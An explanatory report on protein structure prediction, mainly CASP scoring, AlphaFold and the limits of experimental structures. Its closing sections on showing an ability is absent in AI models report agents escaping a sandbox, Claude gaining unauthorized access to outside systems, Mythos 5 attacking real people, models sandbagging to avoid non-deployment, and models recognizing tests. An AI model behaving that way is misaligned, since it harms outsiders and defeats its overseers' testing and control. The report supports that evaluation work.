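CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program takes one backbone atom from each amino acid and lays the predicted positions over the measured ones as closely as it can. It calculates the percentage of positions that lie within 1 ångström of where they should be, then does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and the backbone atoms of neighboring amino acids are about 3.8 ångströms apart. GDT_TS is the mean of the four percentages. If they are 60, 80, 92 and 98, then

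GDT_TS = (60 + 80 + 92 + 98) / 4 = 82.5.

A position off by half an ångström counts toward all four percentages, while one off by 5 ångströms counts toward only the last.

An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), is the square root of the average squared error, so a few large errors can dominate it. Suppose 95 of 100 positions are off by 0.5 ångströms and the other five, in a loose tail, are off by 20. The RMSD is 4.5 ångströms. A model in which every position is off by 4.5 ångströms has the same RMSD, although no part of it is accurate. The GDT_TS is 95 for the first model and 25 for the second.

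For very good models, assessors often use a stricter version, GDT_HA, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If 30% of the positions in the first example were within 0.5 ångströms, its GDT_HA would be (30 + 60 + 80 + 92) / 4 = 65.5.

Both scores cover only the backbone, so a model can score well even if many of its side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids, point the wrong way. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found room for improvement even in side chains buried inside the protein. For complexes, assessors also look at where the chains touch. In *Impact of AlphaFold on Structure Prediction of Protein Complexes*, Lensink, Brysbaert and colleagues gave high-quality models 3 points, medium-quality models 2 and acceptable models 1.

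CASP ranks groups by the sum of their z-scores rather than by their average GDT_TS, because a GDT_TS of 70 may be poor on one target and outstanding on another. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a result is above or below the average for that target. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, a model with 70 gets +2. CASP also sets a minimum z-score for each target, −2 in one version of the ranking and 0 in another, so that one failed attempt at something risky doesn't cancel out a group's good results elsewhere. Because z-scores only compare groups with each other, a group can come first in a category where every prediction was bad.

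### Slow progress, then AlphaFold

For CASP's first two decades, entrants did well mainly when a target resembled a protein of known structure, which they could use as a template. From 2006 to 2016, the best group's median GDT_TS on the hardest targets stayed at roughly 40 or below. In 2014, assessors singled out one group's successful prediction for a 256-amino-acid protein with no recognizable template.

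DeepMind entered the original AlphaFold in 2018 and came first, with a median score of just under 60 on the hardest targets. AlphaFold accurately predicted 24 of the 43 hardest domains, compared with 14 for the next best method. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 across all targets. Its median backbone error was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. According to The Decoder, it predicted 70 of nearly 100 structures as accurately as experiments do.

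DeepMind could not have copied the structure of one of the 2020 targets, because nobody had it, not even the laboratory studying it. Andrei Lupas's group in Tübingen had X-ray data on the protein but had failed for about ten years to work out the structure from them. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point, they solved it in half an hour.

DeepMind did not enter in 2022, but most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. Many improved on it by collecting more related sequences for the program to compare, which helped with some of the hardest targets. The biggest advance was in predicting complexes, where scores for reproducing the contacts between chains almost doubled from 2020.

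In 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models to CASP for more than 150 targets. The assessors of single-protein predictions found that entrants had not missed the fold of any evaluation unit, and called progress since 2022 "very subtle". More groups than before beat ColabFold, a free and widely used version of AlphaFold 2, partly because many had adopted AlphaFold 3, which came out during the contest. The CASP organizers said the results suggested a plateau.

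Single-domain scores were bound to plateau, because scores above 90 can't rise much and the experimental structures themselves contain small errors. The other categories still had plenty of room to improve. The table combines the findings of Abriata and Dal Peraro with those of the organizers.

| What entrants predicted in 2024 | How they did |
|---|---|
| Single domains | Nearly solved, apart from local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations |
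| Protein complexes | Some progress, with difficulty on complicated arrangements |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | A major failure area for deep learning |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | Often good on position but short of experimental accuracy; unreliable on binding strength |
| RNA and DNA | Deep learning usually no better than older methods |

The failure on antibodies follows from how AlphaFold 2 works. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other useful. Over millions of years, this leaves a pattern across related species, which AlphaFold 2 uses to infer which parts are close together. But a body makes new antibodies within weeks of an infection, so an antibody and its target haven't evolved together long enough to leave this pattern. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen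 Complexes* describes two ways around this problem: generating a huge number of candidate structures and selecting from them, or using a design like AlphaFold 3's, which relies less on evolutionary comparison.

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein, and a drug developer needs to know both where a molecule binds and how strongly. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 placed small molecules better than many entrants and some dedicated programs did. But Abriata and Dal Peraro call the predictions of binding strength "totally unreliable".

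### CASP17 and its first results

The organizers built the 2026 round around these weaknesses. They gave immune complexes their own category, covering antibodies, nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) and the receptors that T cells use to recognize infected cells. They also sought RNA and DNA structures unlike any already known, difficult proteins such as those from viruses and cell membranes, and sets of small molecules from drug design. A total of 269 groups registered, 195 of them expert groups and 74 servers.

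Another category, conformational ensembles, covers molecules that take more than one shape. If experiments have measured each of a few distinct shapes, the assessors can score predictions in the usual way. For other molecules, laboratories have only data that reflect many shapes at once, so the assessors calculate what data the predicted set of shapes would produce and compare that with the real data.

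The results came out around the time of the conference in Rome, which began on November 30. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins, stoichiometry, immune complexes and complexes overall. The team also led the server ranking for complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA. Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs side by side and then selects among their structures, a step most groups had been weak at in 2024.

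Mao and Yang's information consists of rankings from the supercomputing center, which was part of the winning team. Ranking first on immune complexes doesn't show that the predictions were accurate enough for designing antibodies, or that the plateau has ended. Judging either would require the scores themselves and a comparison with 2024 scores on targets of similar difficulty.

### RNA claims that failed a blind test

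According to GoldLab Foundation, CASP's founders assume that a modeling method can be assessed effectively only when it produces models without knowledge of the answers. They therefore rejected testing methods on structures that are already public, although this would be much easier. Events in RNA prediction support their view.

The organizers of the 2024 blind tests of RNA structure prediction found that deep-learning methods were usually no better than classical ones, and that both failed badly when no similar structure was known. These results contradicted some earlier claims that deep learning had solved the problem, and a later challenge on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, led to the same conclusion. Miao and Westhof, who work on RNA-Puzzles, a separate blind contest, report that a template-based method outperformed the others on Kaggle and that AlphaFold 3 "is not much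 better".

A test on published structures can overstate a method's accuracy because the method may have been trained on the same or similar structures. Laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, and many of the known RNA structures resemble each other. A test RNA may therefore closely resemble one in the training data. Suppose a method scores 90 on RNAs with a close relative in the training data and 30 on the rest. It would average 78 on a benchmark where 80% of the RNAs have such a relative, but only 42 on one where 20% do.

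An unpublished RNA can also resemble a published one, so blind testing doesn't fully remove this problem. Miao and Westhof want contests to check for such resemblances and report results separately for targets with and without templates. They also object that RNA-Puzzles ranks servers, which get 48 hours, alongside experts, who get three to four weeks.

The new methods can improve on a template. In one example, the AI program Boltz-2 came within 2.4 ångströms of the true structure, while the template was off by 4.2. But for another RNA, the best of six programs found only 14 of the 27 pairs of units that bind to each other, even though that is a simpler task than predicting the full shape.

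The number of targets limits what a blind contest can show. The 2022 round had 12 RNA targets. If a method's scores vary between targets with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 12 targets has a standard error of about 6 points, so a lead of 5 points could easily be luck. Partway through the 2026 season, the organizers had released 35 RNA targets, which would reduce the standard error to about 3.4 points.

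### Whether general-purpose AI models can fold proteins

The same question about recall came up in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their general-purpose models could predict protein structures. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* mentions a benchmark in which such models beat the best automated methods of the early CASP rounds on those rounds' tasks. Those structures have been public for decades, so the result doesn't show whether the models worked out the shapes or remembered them. Ouyang had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 with stricter controls, including checking its reasoning for memorized answers, and concluded that it was relying on recall.

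Zheng tested 12 coding agents on targets from the 2024 round and barred them from using specialized neural networks such as AlphaFold. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. The targets were no longer secret, but the low score without databases suggests that the agent had not simply memorized them. It relied heavily on finding similar proteins. With database access, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on targets with a close template, but scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3 when a search found no template.

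Testing models on new material can rule out memorized answers. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) describes such a test for a related ability. Given the start of a little-studied protein, the latest Claude models can predict the next amino acid, which Tu attributes to training on large numbers of protein sequences. To check that the models weren't reciting stored sequences, Tu and a colleague also tested them on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. None had an earlier relative that matched it at half or more of its positions, but the models could still predict them. This is good evidence of a general ability with sequences, but it doesn't show that the models can work out proteins' shapes.

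Developers can test predicted shapes in a similar way without waiting two years. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, releases the sequences of new entries a few days before their structures. A project called CAMEO has used that gap to send the sequences to prediction servers every week and score the predictions when the structures appear.

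## Limits of experimental structures as the answer key

CASP and CAMEO both treat the experimental structure as the right answer. This was safe when most predictions were off by many ångströms. The best predictions are now within about 1 ångström of the experimental structure, and two experimental structures of the same protein can differ by nearly that much. When a prediction and an experimental structure differ by this little, either could be wrong, or both could be right about different states of the protein.

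Laboratories infer the positions of a protein's atoms from indirect measurements. In X-ray crystallography, scientists grow a crystal from a huge number of copies of the protein, record how it scatters X-rays, and calculate a map of electron density. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), they freeze many copies and combine images of them into a similar map. In both methods, someone then builds a model of the atoms to fit the map. CASP scores predictions against this model, so its answer key is an interpretation of the data, and a blurred map leaves a lot of room for different ones.

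### How closely two experiments agree

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared 926 pairs of high-resolution structures, each pair showing the same protein in two different crystal arrangements. The median RMSD between the two backbones was 0.6 ångströms, and 5% of backbone positions were more than 2 ångströms apart.

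CASP's assessors use differences like these to set a ceiling on meaningful scores. Two crystal forms of one protein typically score about 90 GDT_TS against each other, so a prediction that scores 90 is about as close to the answer key as a second experiment would be. According to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, the winning group in 2022 reached 90 on 53 of its 107 targets. On those targets, an extra point or two may reflect how one crystal happened to form more than the quality of the prediction.

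### Mismatches that may not be prediction errors

Each copy of a protein in a crystal presses against its neighbors, which can push parts of it out of their usual shape. A predictor who models a single chain has no information about those neighbors. In good models, the CASP15 assessors found that about 40% of the stretches of three or more amino acids that were off by at least 3 ångströms on average were at a contact with a neighboring copy in the crystal or with another chain. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because many accurately predicted amino acids are at such contacts too. But the assessors also found that individual amino acids at crystal contacts had significantly larger errors in the models of all five groups they examined.

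In an extreme case, an insect-virus protein forms crystals so tightly packed that each copy touches at least 16 others. Its first 30 amino acids pack against four neighboring copies rather than against the rest of their own chain, and dissolving the crystal destroys the protein's shape. The best first-choice model scored only 39. The protein also has few known relatives, which makes prediction harder, so the packing probably explains only part of the low score.

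Flexible regions cause a similar problem, because a loop that keeps moving has no single correct position. Crystallographers give each atom a B-factor, which is higher when the atom's position is blurred, and the CASP15 assessors found that prediction errors rose with it. In *Protein target highlights in CASP15*, Alexander, Durairaj and colleagues (2023) collected the views of laboratories that had supplied targets. One laboratory had studied TurandotA, a fruit-fly protein with a floppy loop, and suspects that the loop prevents any model from scoring above about 70 to 76. The top models still placed the loop correctly, as a lid over a water-repelling patch. The laboratory's scientists say these models would have led them to the same conclusions and follow-up experiments as their own structure did.

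Some maps are too blurred to show the atoms. *Cryo‐EM Analysis in CASP16* (Mulvaney, Kryshtafovych and Topf, 2025) describes a 2024 target whose map had an average resolution of 2.2 ångströms, fine enough to show side chains throughout. Another target's map averaged 6.5 ångströms, and parts of it showed only the outlines of whole domains. The laboratory filled in those parts by fitting AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 predictions into the map. Scoring an entrant on those parts means comparing one prediction with another, so an entrant who used AlphaFold could get credit for repeating its mistakes.

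A protein or RNA molecule can also have several true shapes. For two of the 2024 targets, scientists could sort the images into two distinct shapes and build a structure for each. Smaller movements blur the map instead. Mulvaney and colleagues found that when a group submitted five accurate models of one target, the models tended to differ most where the map was most blurred. For an RNA molecule with a moving part, the correlation between model disagreement and blur averaged 0.8 across groups. Disagreement among good models may therefore indicate real movement, though only six targets had predictions accurate enough for this test.

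### Using the raw data as a tie-breaker

When a prediction and a laboratory's model disagree, the density map can often show which is right. Mulvaney and colleagues cut each prediction into overlapping pieces of 11 amino acids, lay each piece over the matching part of the laboratory's model, and calculate how well each fits the map. If the predicted piece fits better, the laboratory's model probably has a mistake there.

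In 2024, accurate predictions exposed clear errors in three of the laboratories' structures, which led to corrections. One was the structure of the complex that copies Borna virus's genetic material. A group's prediction fit the map better than the laboratory's model in some loops but worse in many other places, so replacing the whole model with the prediction would have introduced more errors than it fixed. Checking structures this way also depends on laboratories sharing their maps, which they did for 38 of 47 cryo-EM structures that year.

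The same idea can find errors in structures published long ago. In a register error, the backbone is roughly right, but a stretch of amino acids is shifted along it by one or more places. Sánchez Rodríguez, Simpkin and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors in PDB depositions*, used AlphaFold 2 to predict which amino acids are close together, then compared these contacts with those in published structures. Their program flagged a possible error if shifting a stretch along the chain made the two sets of contacts match better.

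Researchers used a program that relies on AlphaFold's predictions to check 16,662 Protein Data Bank entries with resolutions between 3 and 5 ångströms. It found possible register errors in 2,954 of them, or 17%. For 403 of the 4,606 distinct errors, a higher-resolution structure of the same protein was available. In 350 of these cases, or 87%, the program found no error in the higher-resolution structure, which suggests that better data had allowed someone to fix the mistake. This check is not fully independent, because many of the higher-resolution structures may have been in AlphaFold's training data. But when the researchers corrected the flagged stretches, most fit the original experimental data better than before.

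Predictions also help laboratories solve structures. X-ray data alone don't give a density map, and a common way to get one is to start from a similar structure. Scientists studying the bacterial protein TsaB had good X-ray data, but no known relative worked as a starting point, so they used a model from the AlphaFold database, which did work. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a larger test on 215 structures that laboratories had solved by a different experimental method, probably because starting from known structures had failed. AlphaFold's predictions worked as starting points for 208 of them. This is a fairly demanding check, because a starting model usually has to be within about 1.5 ångströms of the real structure to work.

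### AlphaFold compared with density maps

Some researchers had suggested that AlphaFold might be more accurate than the published structures, and that some of its apparent errors might really be the laboratories' mistakes. Terwilliger and colleagues tested this on 102 density maps that they had calculated using AlphaFold predictions but not the published structures, so any bias should have favored AlphaFold.

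The experimental structures still fit the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Bending each prediction to correct overall distortions and misplaced domains raised the predictions' average to only 0.67.

The researchers also compared side chains, leaving out low-confidence regions and crystal contacts. About 20% of AlphaFold's side chains differed substantially from the published ones, and 7% clearly contradicted the map. Between two crystal forms of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold did no better on the amino acids that mattered most to the laboratories. Of the 733 that their papers mentioned by name, 53 (7%) had side chains that contradicted the map. These figures are for AlphaFold 2, and newer programs may do better.

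### Testing the confidence scores

If nobody has measured a protein's structure, users rely on AlphaFold's own confidence score, pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. The score estimates how well the predicted distances between that amino acid and its surroundings would match an experimental structure.

A confidence score is well calibrated if amino acids with a predicted score of 80 average about 80 when measured. DeepMind found that pLDDT was too high about as often as it was too low, and that its correlation with the true score was 0.76. It is therefore right on average but leaves about 42% of the variation in accuracy unexplained (1 − 0.76²). In CASP15, confidence scores from standard versions of AlphaFold 2 were among the most accurate submitted.

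Terwilliger and colleagues measured how far backbone positions were from the published structures at each level of confidence:

| Comparison | Median difference (ångströms) | Share off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| AlphaFold, pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| AlphaFold, pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| AlphaFold, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystal forms | 0.3 | 5% |

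The score is clearly informative, but one in ten positions rated "very high confidence" is still off by more than 2 ångströms. An error that size may not matter to someone comparing distantly related proteins, whose shapes often differ by 2 or 3 ångströms anyway, but it could mislead someone working out how a drug fits into a pocket.

A structure with a high pLDDT can also be wrong overall. pLDDT describes each amino acid's local surroundings, so two accurately predicted domains can both score well even if the angle between them is wrong. For complexes, AlphaFold provides separate scores for the contacts between chains. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts these scores into probabilities that a contact meets a set standard of accuracy. Its method, isotonic calibration, uses past predictions to estimate how often contacts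 with a given score met the standard, and requires that this share never fall as the score rises. If a new complex gets a probability of 0.7, about 70% of comparable predictions should meet the standard.

CASP's organizers now consider modelers' own accuracy estimates consistently reliable. In 2026 they added tests of such estimates for RNA, DNA and small molecules bound to proteins. Judging other people's models is harder. *Highlights of model quality assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which entrants had to pick the best five of up to 8,040 models. In CASP's accuracy tests generally, the strongest methods compare many models and favor those that agree. But biologists rarely have many independent models of the protein they are studying, and models from similar programs may agree because they share a mistake.

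### From a hundred targets to a billion predictions

CASP assessed 93 targets in 2022. The AlphaFold database has more than 200 million predicted structures, about two million times as many. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that the research institute Biohub used a program called ESMFold2 to produce a newer collection, the ESM Atlas, which has 1.1 billion.

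The main problem is that CASP's targets are far from a random sample of the proteins in these databases. They are proteins that a laboratory wanted to study, managed to produce and could measure. Most of the ESM Atlas comes from DNA collected in places such as soil and the ocean, and scientists know very little about many of those proteins. With a random sample, the size of the database would barely matter. If someone measured 100 proteins chosen at random and 90 of the predictions were correct, the 95% interval for the share of correct predictions in the whole database would be about 84% to 96%, whether it held a million structures or a billion.

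An accuracy measured on well-studied proteins can't simply be applied to a whole database, because the mix of confidence scores can be very different. In the sample behind the table, 86% of amino acids had a confidence score (pLDDT) above 90. Among AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins, only 36% do, and 42% are below 70. If the error rates in the table applied to both groups, about 13% of positions in the sample would be off by more than 2 ångströms, compared with just over 40% across human proteins. The 40% figure is rough, partly because many low-confidence regions probably have no fixed shape to predict.

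Adjusting for confidence in this way assumes that the scores stay calibrated on unfamiliar proteins, and researchers can test that only by measuring more such proteins. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University told Callaway and Naddaf that his biggest question about ESMFold2 is how well it handles proteins very different from known ones. His team found that the first version was not especially good at this.

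Overlap with the training data makes such questions harder to answer from CASP's averages. In 2022, 47 of the 109 evaluation units were easy to model from a known structure, and only 39 had no useful template. Most groups did badly on 18 units, 17 of which had no useful template. The other 22 units without a template were predicted fairly well, so unfamiliar structures are not always hard to predict. The hardest targets also had few related sequences for the programs to compare. Seven of the 18 came from viruses, which evolve quickly, compared with 6 of the other 91.

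### Who supplies the answers and who pays

In 2022 laboratories suggested 103 targets for CASP and the organizers released 98, but five had no finished structure in time for the assessment. The remaining 93 came from 48 research groups in 14 countries, 23 of them in the United States. If few laboratories are working on a type of molecule, CASP can provide little evidence of how well programs predict it, however many predictions people publish.

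The contest also nearly ran out of money. *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a grant record from the US National Institutes of Health, lists an award of $638,990 for 2024 and a project period that ended on May 31, 2025. According to a news report quoted in a forum thread about CASP, the organizers applied for a renewal in 2024 but got no assurance about its future. The University of California, Davis, was paying the staff from emergency funds that would run out on August 8, 2025.

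The 2026 round went ahead after DeepMind's gift, but a one-time payment from a company whose programs CASP evaluates is not a lasting solution. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that DeepMind's AlphaFold team had broken up, which may make further DeepMind support less likely.

### What a correct shape leaves open

Even a perfect structure may not show what a protein does. The laboratory that solved TurandotA's structure still doesn't know its function. The CASP15 assessors used two programs to look for signs of DNA binding in the experimental structures of three DNA-binding proteins, and the programs recognized only one. Better structure predictions would not have helped with the other two, because the programs were already using the experimental structures.

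Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model gets a protein's functional parts right. Many enzymes depend on two or three amino acids being in exactly the right positions. For one such enzyme in CASP15, a model with a GDT_HA of 79 had these amino acids off by 2.4 ångströms because one side chain pointed the wrong way. Another model scored only 51 because its domains were badly arranged, but its key amino acids were within 0.34 ångströms of their correct positions relative to each other. The second model would be more useful for studying how the enzyme works.

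One of the 2022 targets for predicting where small molecules bind was MfnG, an enzyme that attaches a small chemical group to the amino acid tyrosine. The best models placed the molecule that supplies this group, called the donor, within about 0.5 ångströms of its true position. Many known enzymes bind the donor in a similar way. Tyrosine's binding site was less familiar, and the best models were off by up to 1.2 ångströms. The teams that placed the donor best often did so with their fourth or fifth choice of model, so a user who trusted a team's first choice would have got a worse answer.

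The way people count successes can make this problem look smaller than it is. *CoDock-Ligand* describes a method used to submit 25 placements of each molecule in CASP15. Its developers reported the best of the 25, counting an error of up to 2 ångströms as high quality and one above 5 as a failure. Counting only the best of many attempts raises the score, as it does on HumanEval, but a chemist who didn't know the answer would still have to choose among the 25. Even the right placement wouldn't show how tightly the molecule binds, which CASP entrants still couldn't predict reliably in 2024.

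Researchers can test binding directly in the laboratory, without using a structure as the answer key. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design antibodies and other proteins to bind targets involved in cancer and immune disease. Callaway and Naddaf report that a high proportion worked as predicted when the team made and tested them. This is more direct evidence of a useful ability than a high GDT_TS, though the developers were testing their own designs rather than entering a blind contest. The hit rate, the share of tested designs that bind, also depends on how hard the target is, how the team chose which designs to make, and how strong the binding must be to count. Only tests in cells, animals and eventually patients can show whether a protein that binds well in the laboratory has a useful effect on a disease.

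## Showing that an ability is absent

A won game, a checked proof and a designed antibody that binds its target each show that a machine can do something, but people who assess the dangers of an AI model often need evidence that it can't. For example, Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A single demonstration could prove that the model can help, but not that it can't replace the experts.

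In chess, mathematics and protein science, a failure is usually much weaker evidence about ability than a success. An engine that loses a match might win with more thinking time. If Lean rejects a proof, another proof of the theorem may still work. The exceptions are problems where a program can check every case. For example, a computer proof showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be colored with two colors so that no Pythagorean triple is all one color, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

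### Why no general method can certify absence

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, argue that better AI can't remove this difference between success and failure. Their argument is about computer programs:

1. Choose a rule that a program must not break, such as "never leave the sandbox". Anyone can run the program on a given input for a given number of steps and see whether it has broken the rule.
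2. "This program is unsafe" is then an existence claim, which logicians call Σ1. Any input that makes the program break the rule is a witness.
3. "This program is safe" is the matching absence claim, or Π1, because it covers every input and any number of steps.
4. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.
5. A method that could sort all programs into safe and unsafe would solve Turing's problem too. Take any program and build a new one that simulates it harmlessly, then breaks the rule if the simulation stops. The new program is unsafe exactly when the original one stops, so no such sorting method exists.

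Certificates don't get around this. Suppose every safe program had a certificate that a computer could check, and no unsafe program had one. Someone could then search for a certificate and a harmful input at the same time. One of the searches would eventually succeed, showing whether the program is safe.

A better search doesn't solve this either. Suppose an AI system tries a limited number of promising attacks on a program and reports "safe" if they all fail. Kang and Kim prove that it will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs, however well it chooses the attacks. If it wrongly cleared only a finite number, adding a table of those exceptions would make it sort every program correctly, which is impossible. A better model finds more attacks in the same time, but when every attempt fails, the result is the same whether no attack exists or the search hasn't reached one yet.

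### How far the theorem applies to AI models

The proof assumes that at least one unsafe program exists and that running a harmless simulation first neither causes nor prevents a violation. Both assumptions are mild, but the conclusion is narrower than it may sound.

Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe. They look for a property that is true at the start, stays true after each step and excludes a violation. A counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step will never show 7, because it is always even. The proof covers infinitely many steps without running any of them. Programmers have verified some real software this way.

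The theorem also concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so in principle someone could check them all. Thirty bits give about a billion states, which is manageable, but 300 bits give about 2 × 10^90. Kang and Kim therefore treat real systems as if they had infinitely many states. This is reasonable for checking states one by one, but a proof can sometimes rule out huge groups of them at once.

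Infinitely many mistakes can be rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven from 1 to 1,000,000. A search could make infinitely many mistakes and still be right about nearly every program that people use.

The biggest gap is that whether a model can help someone make a weapon is an empirical question, which can't be proved like a theorem. The answer depends on people, materials and equipment, and no computer can settle it by running a program for a fixed number of steps. Kang and Kim acknowledge a similar gap even for software. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested. The testers treated one component as a way to fetch software packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A valid safety proof based on the same description would not have prevented the escape.

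Kang and Kim count a claim as assured only if someone has a proof of it, and they recognize no degrees of assurance. By that standard, passing every test so far gives no assurance about the next input. But most safety decisions don't require certainty, and for these, a long run of failures at a task can be useful evidence that a model lacks the ability.

### What 300 failures show

Suppose a model has the same unknown chance *p* of success on each of *n* independent attempts. The chance that it fails every time is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, set this equal to 5% and take logarithms:

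n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. After 300 failures and no successes, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures with no successes.

A 1% success rate may still be dangerous if users try many times. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 independent attempts and over 99.99% in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing any success, an evaluator would need about 58,000 failures without a success. Repeated attempts help a user most when each failure uses few resources and successes are easy to recognize.

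Independence is also hard to achieve. Suppose the 300 failures come from 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either always succeeds at a task or always fails. Then there are only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26% rather than 1%. That bound applies to other tasks only if the evaluators chose the ten at random from a larger set, and it doesn't cover tasks outside that set, which users may choose.

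Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a small sample can easily miss rare, clustered events. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. A random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 0.6% chance of including one. The search also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. All four came from tests built by the same partner, where a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet, so even a very large sample of other tests could have contained none. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

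The bound also applies only to the tools and methods that the evaluators used. By the same calculation, the attacker that lost all 50 games against an improved KataGo had a success rate below about 6%, but after more training it won 47% of its games. Real users may similarly give a model more time, better software or more training than the evaluators did.

### Models that recognize a test

A chess engine chooses moves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a language model may notice the test and may then behave differently. The evidence that models can recognize tests is much better than the evidence about what they do as a result.

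In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. These scores measure whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

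Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test questions from real conversations fairly well using the internal activity of six open models. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of recognition. The classifier may have partly picked up other differences between test questions and ordinary chat, but counting explicit remarks could still miss many cases in which a model recognizes a test.

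The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of its conduct), according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure does not show that the model concluded it was being evaluated, changed its behavior or hid an ability.

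*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a different measure that Anthropic used. A second model judged whether internal signs that Mythos 5.2 recognized a test were connected to a specific choice it made. It found such a connection in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the recognition changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

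Studies disagree about how suspecting a test affects a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which altering models' internal sense of being tested changed their safety-related behavior, in different directions for different models. It also cites a 2026 experiment on open models in which adding or removing remarks about testing had at most a small effect on their answers. In simulated robot tasks, *SayDo* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, though the episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode, a model reasoned that the test might call for a refusal, decided that it was probably supposed to do the task, and went ahead.

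A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

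### Models that hold back

Most of these findings concern how models behave, but a claim that an ability is absent depends on whether the model tried. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines sandbagging as deliberately underperforming on a test of an ability the model has, which differs from ordinary failure or open refusal.

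Researchers have mostly studied sandbagging by causing it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a study in which researchers told a model to answer incorrectly if the right answer might reveal dangerous information. In another, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research, then told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It scored lower than it did without that condition, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems. According to CMS's summary in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could sandbag when prompted, but there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. The models AISI studied are now at least a year old.

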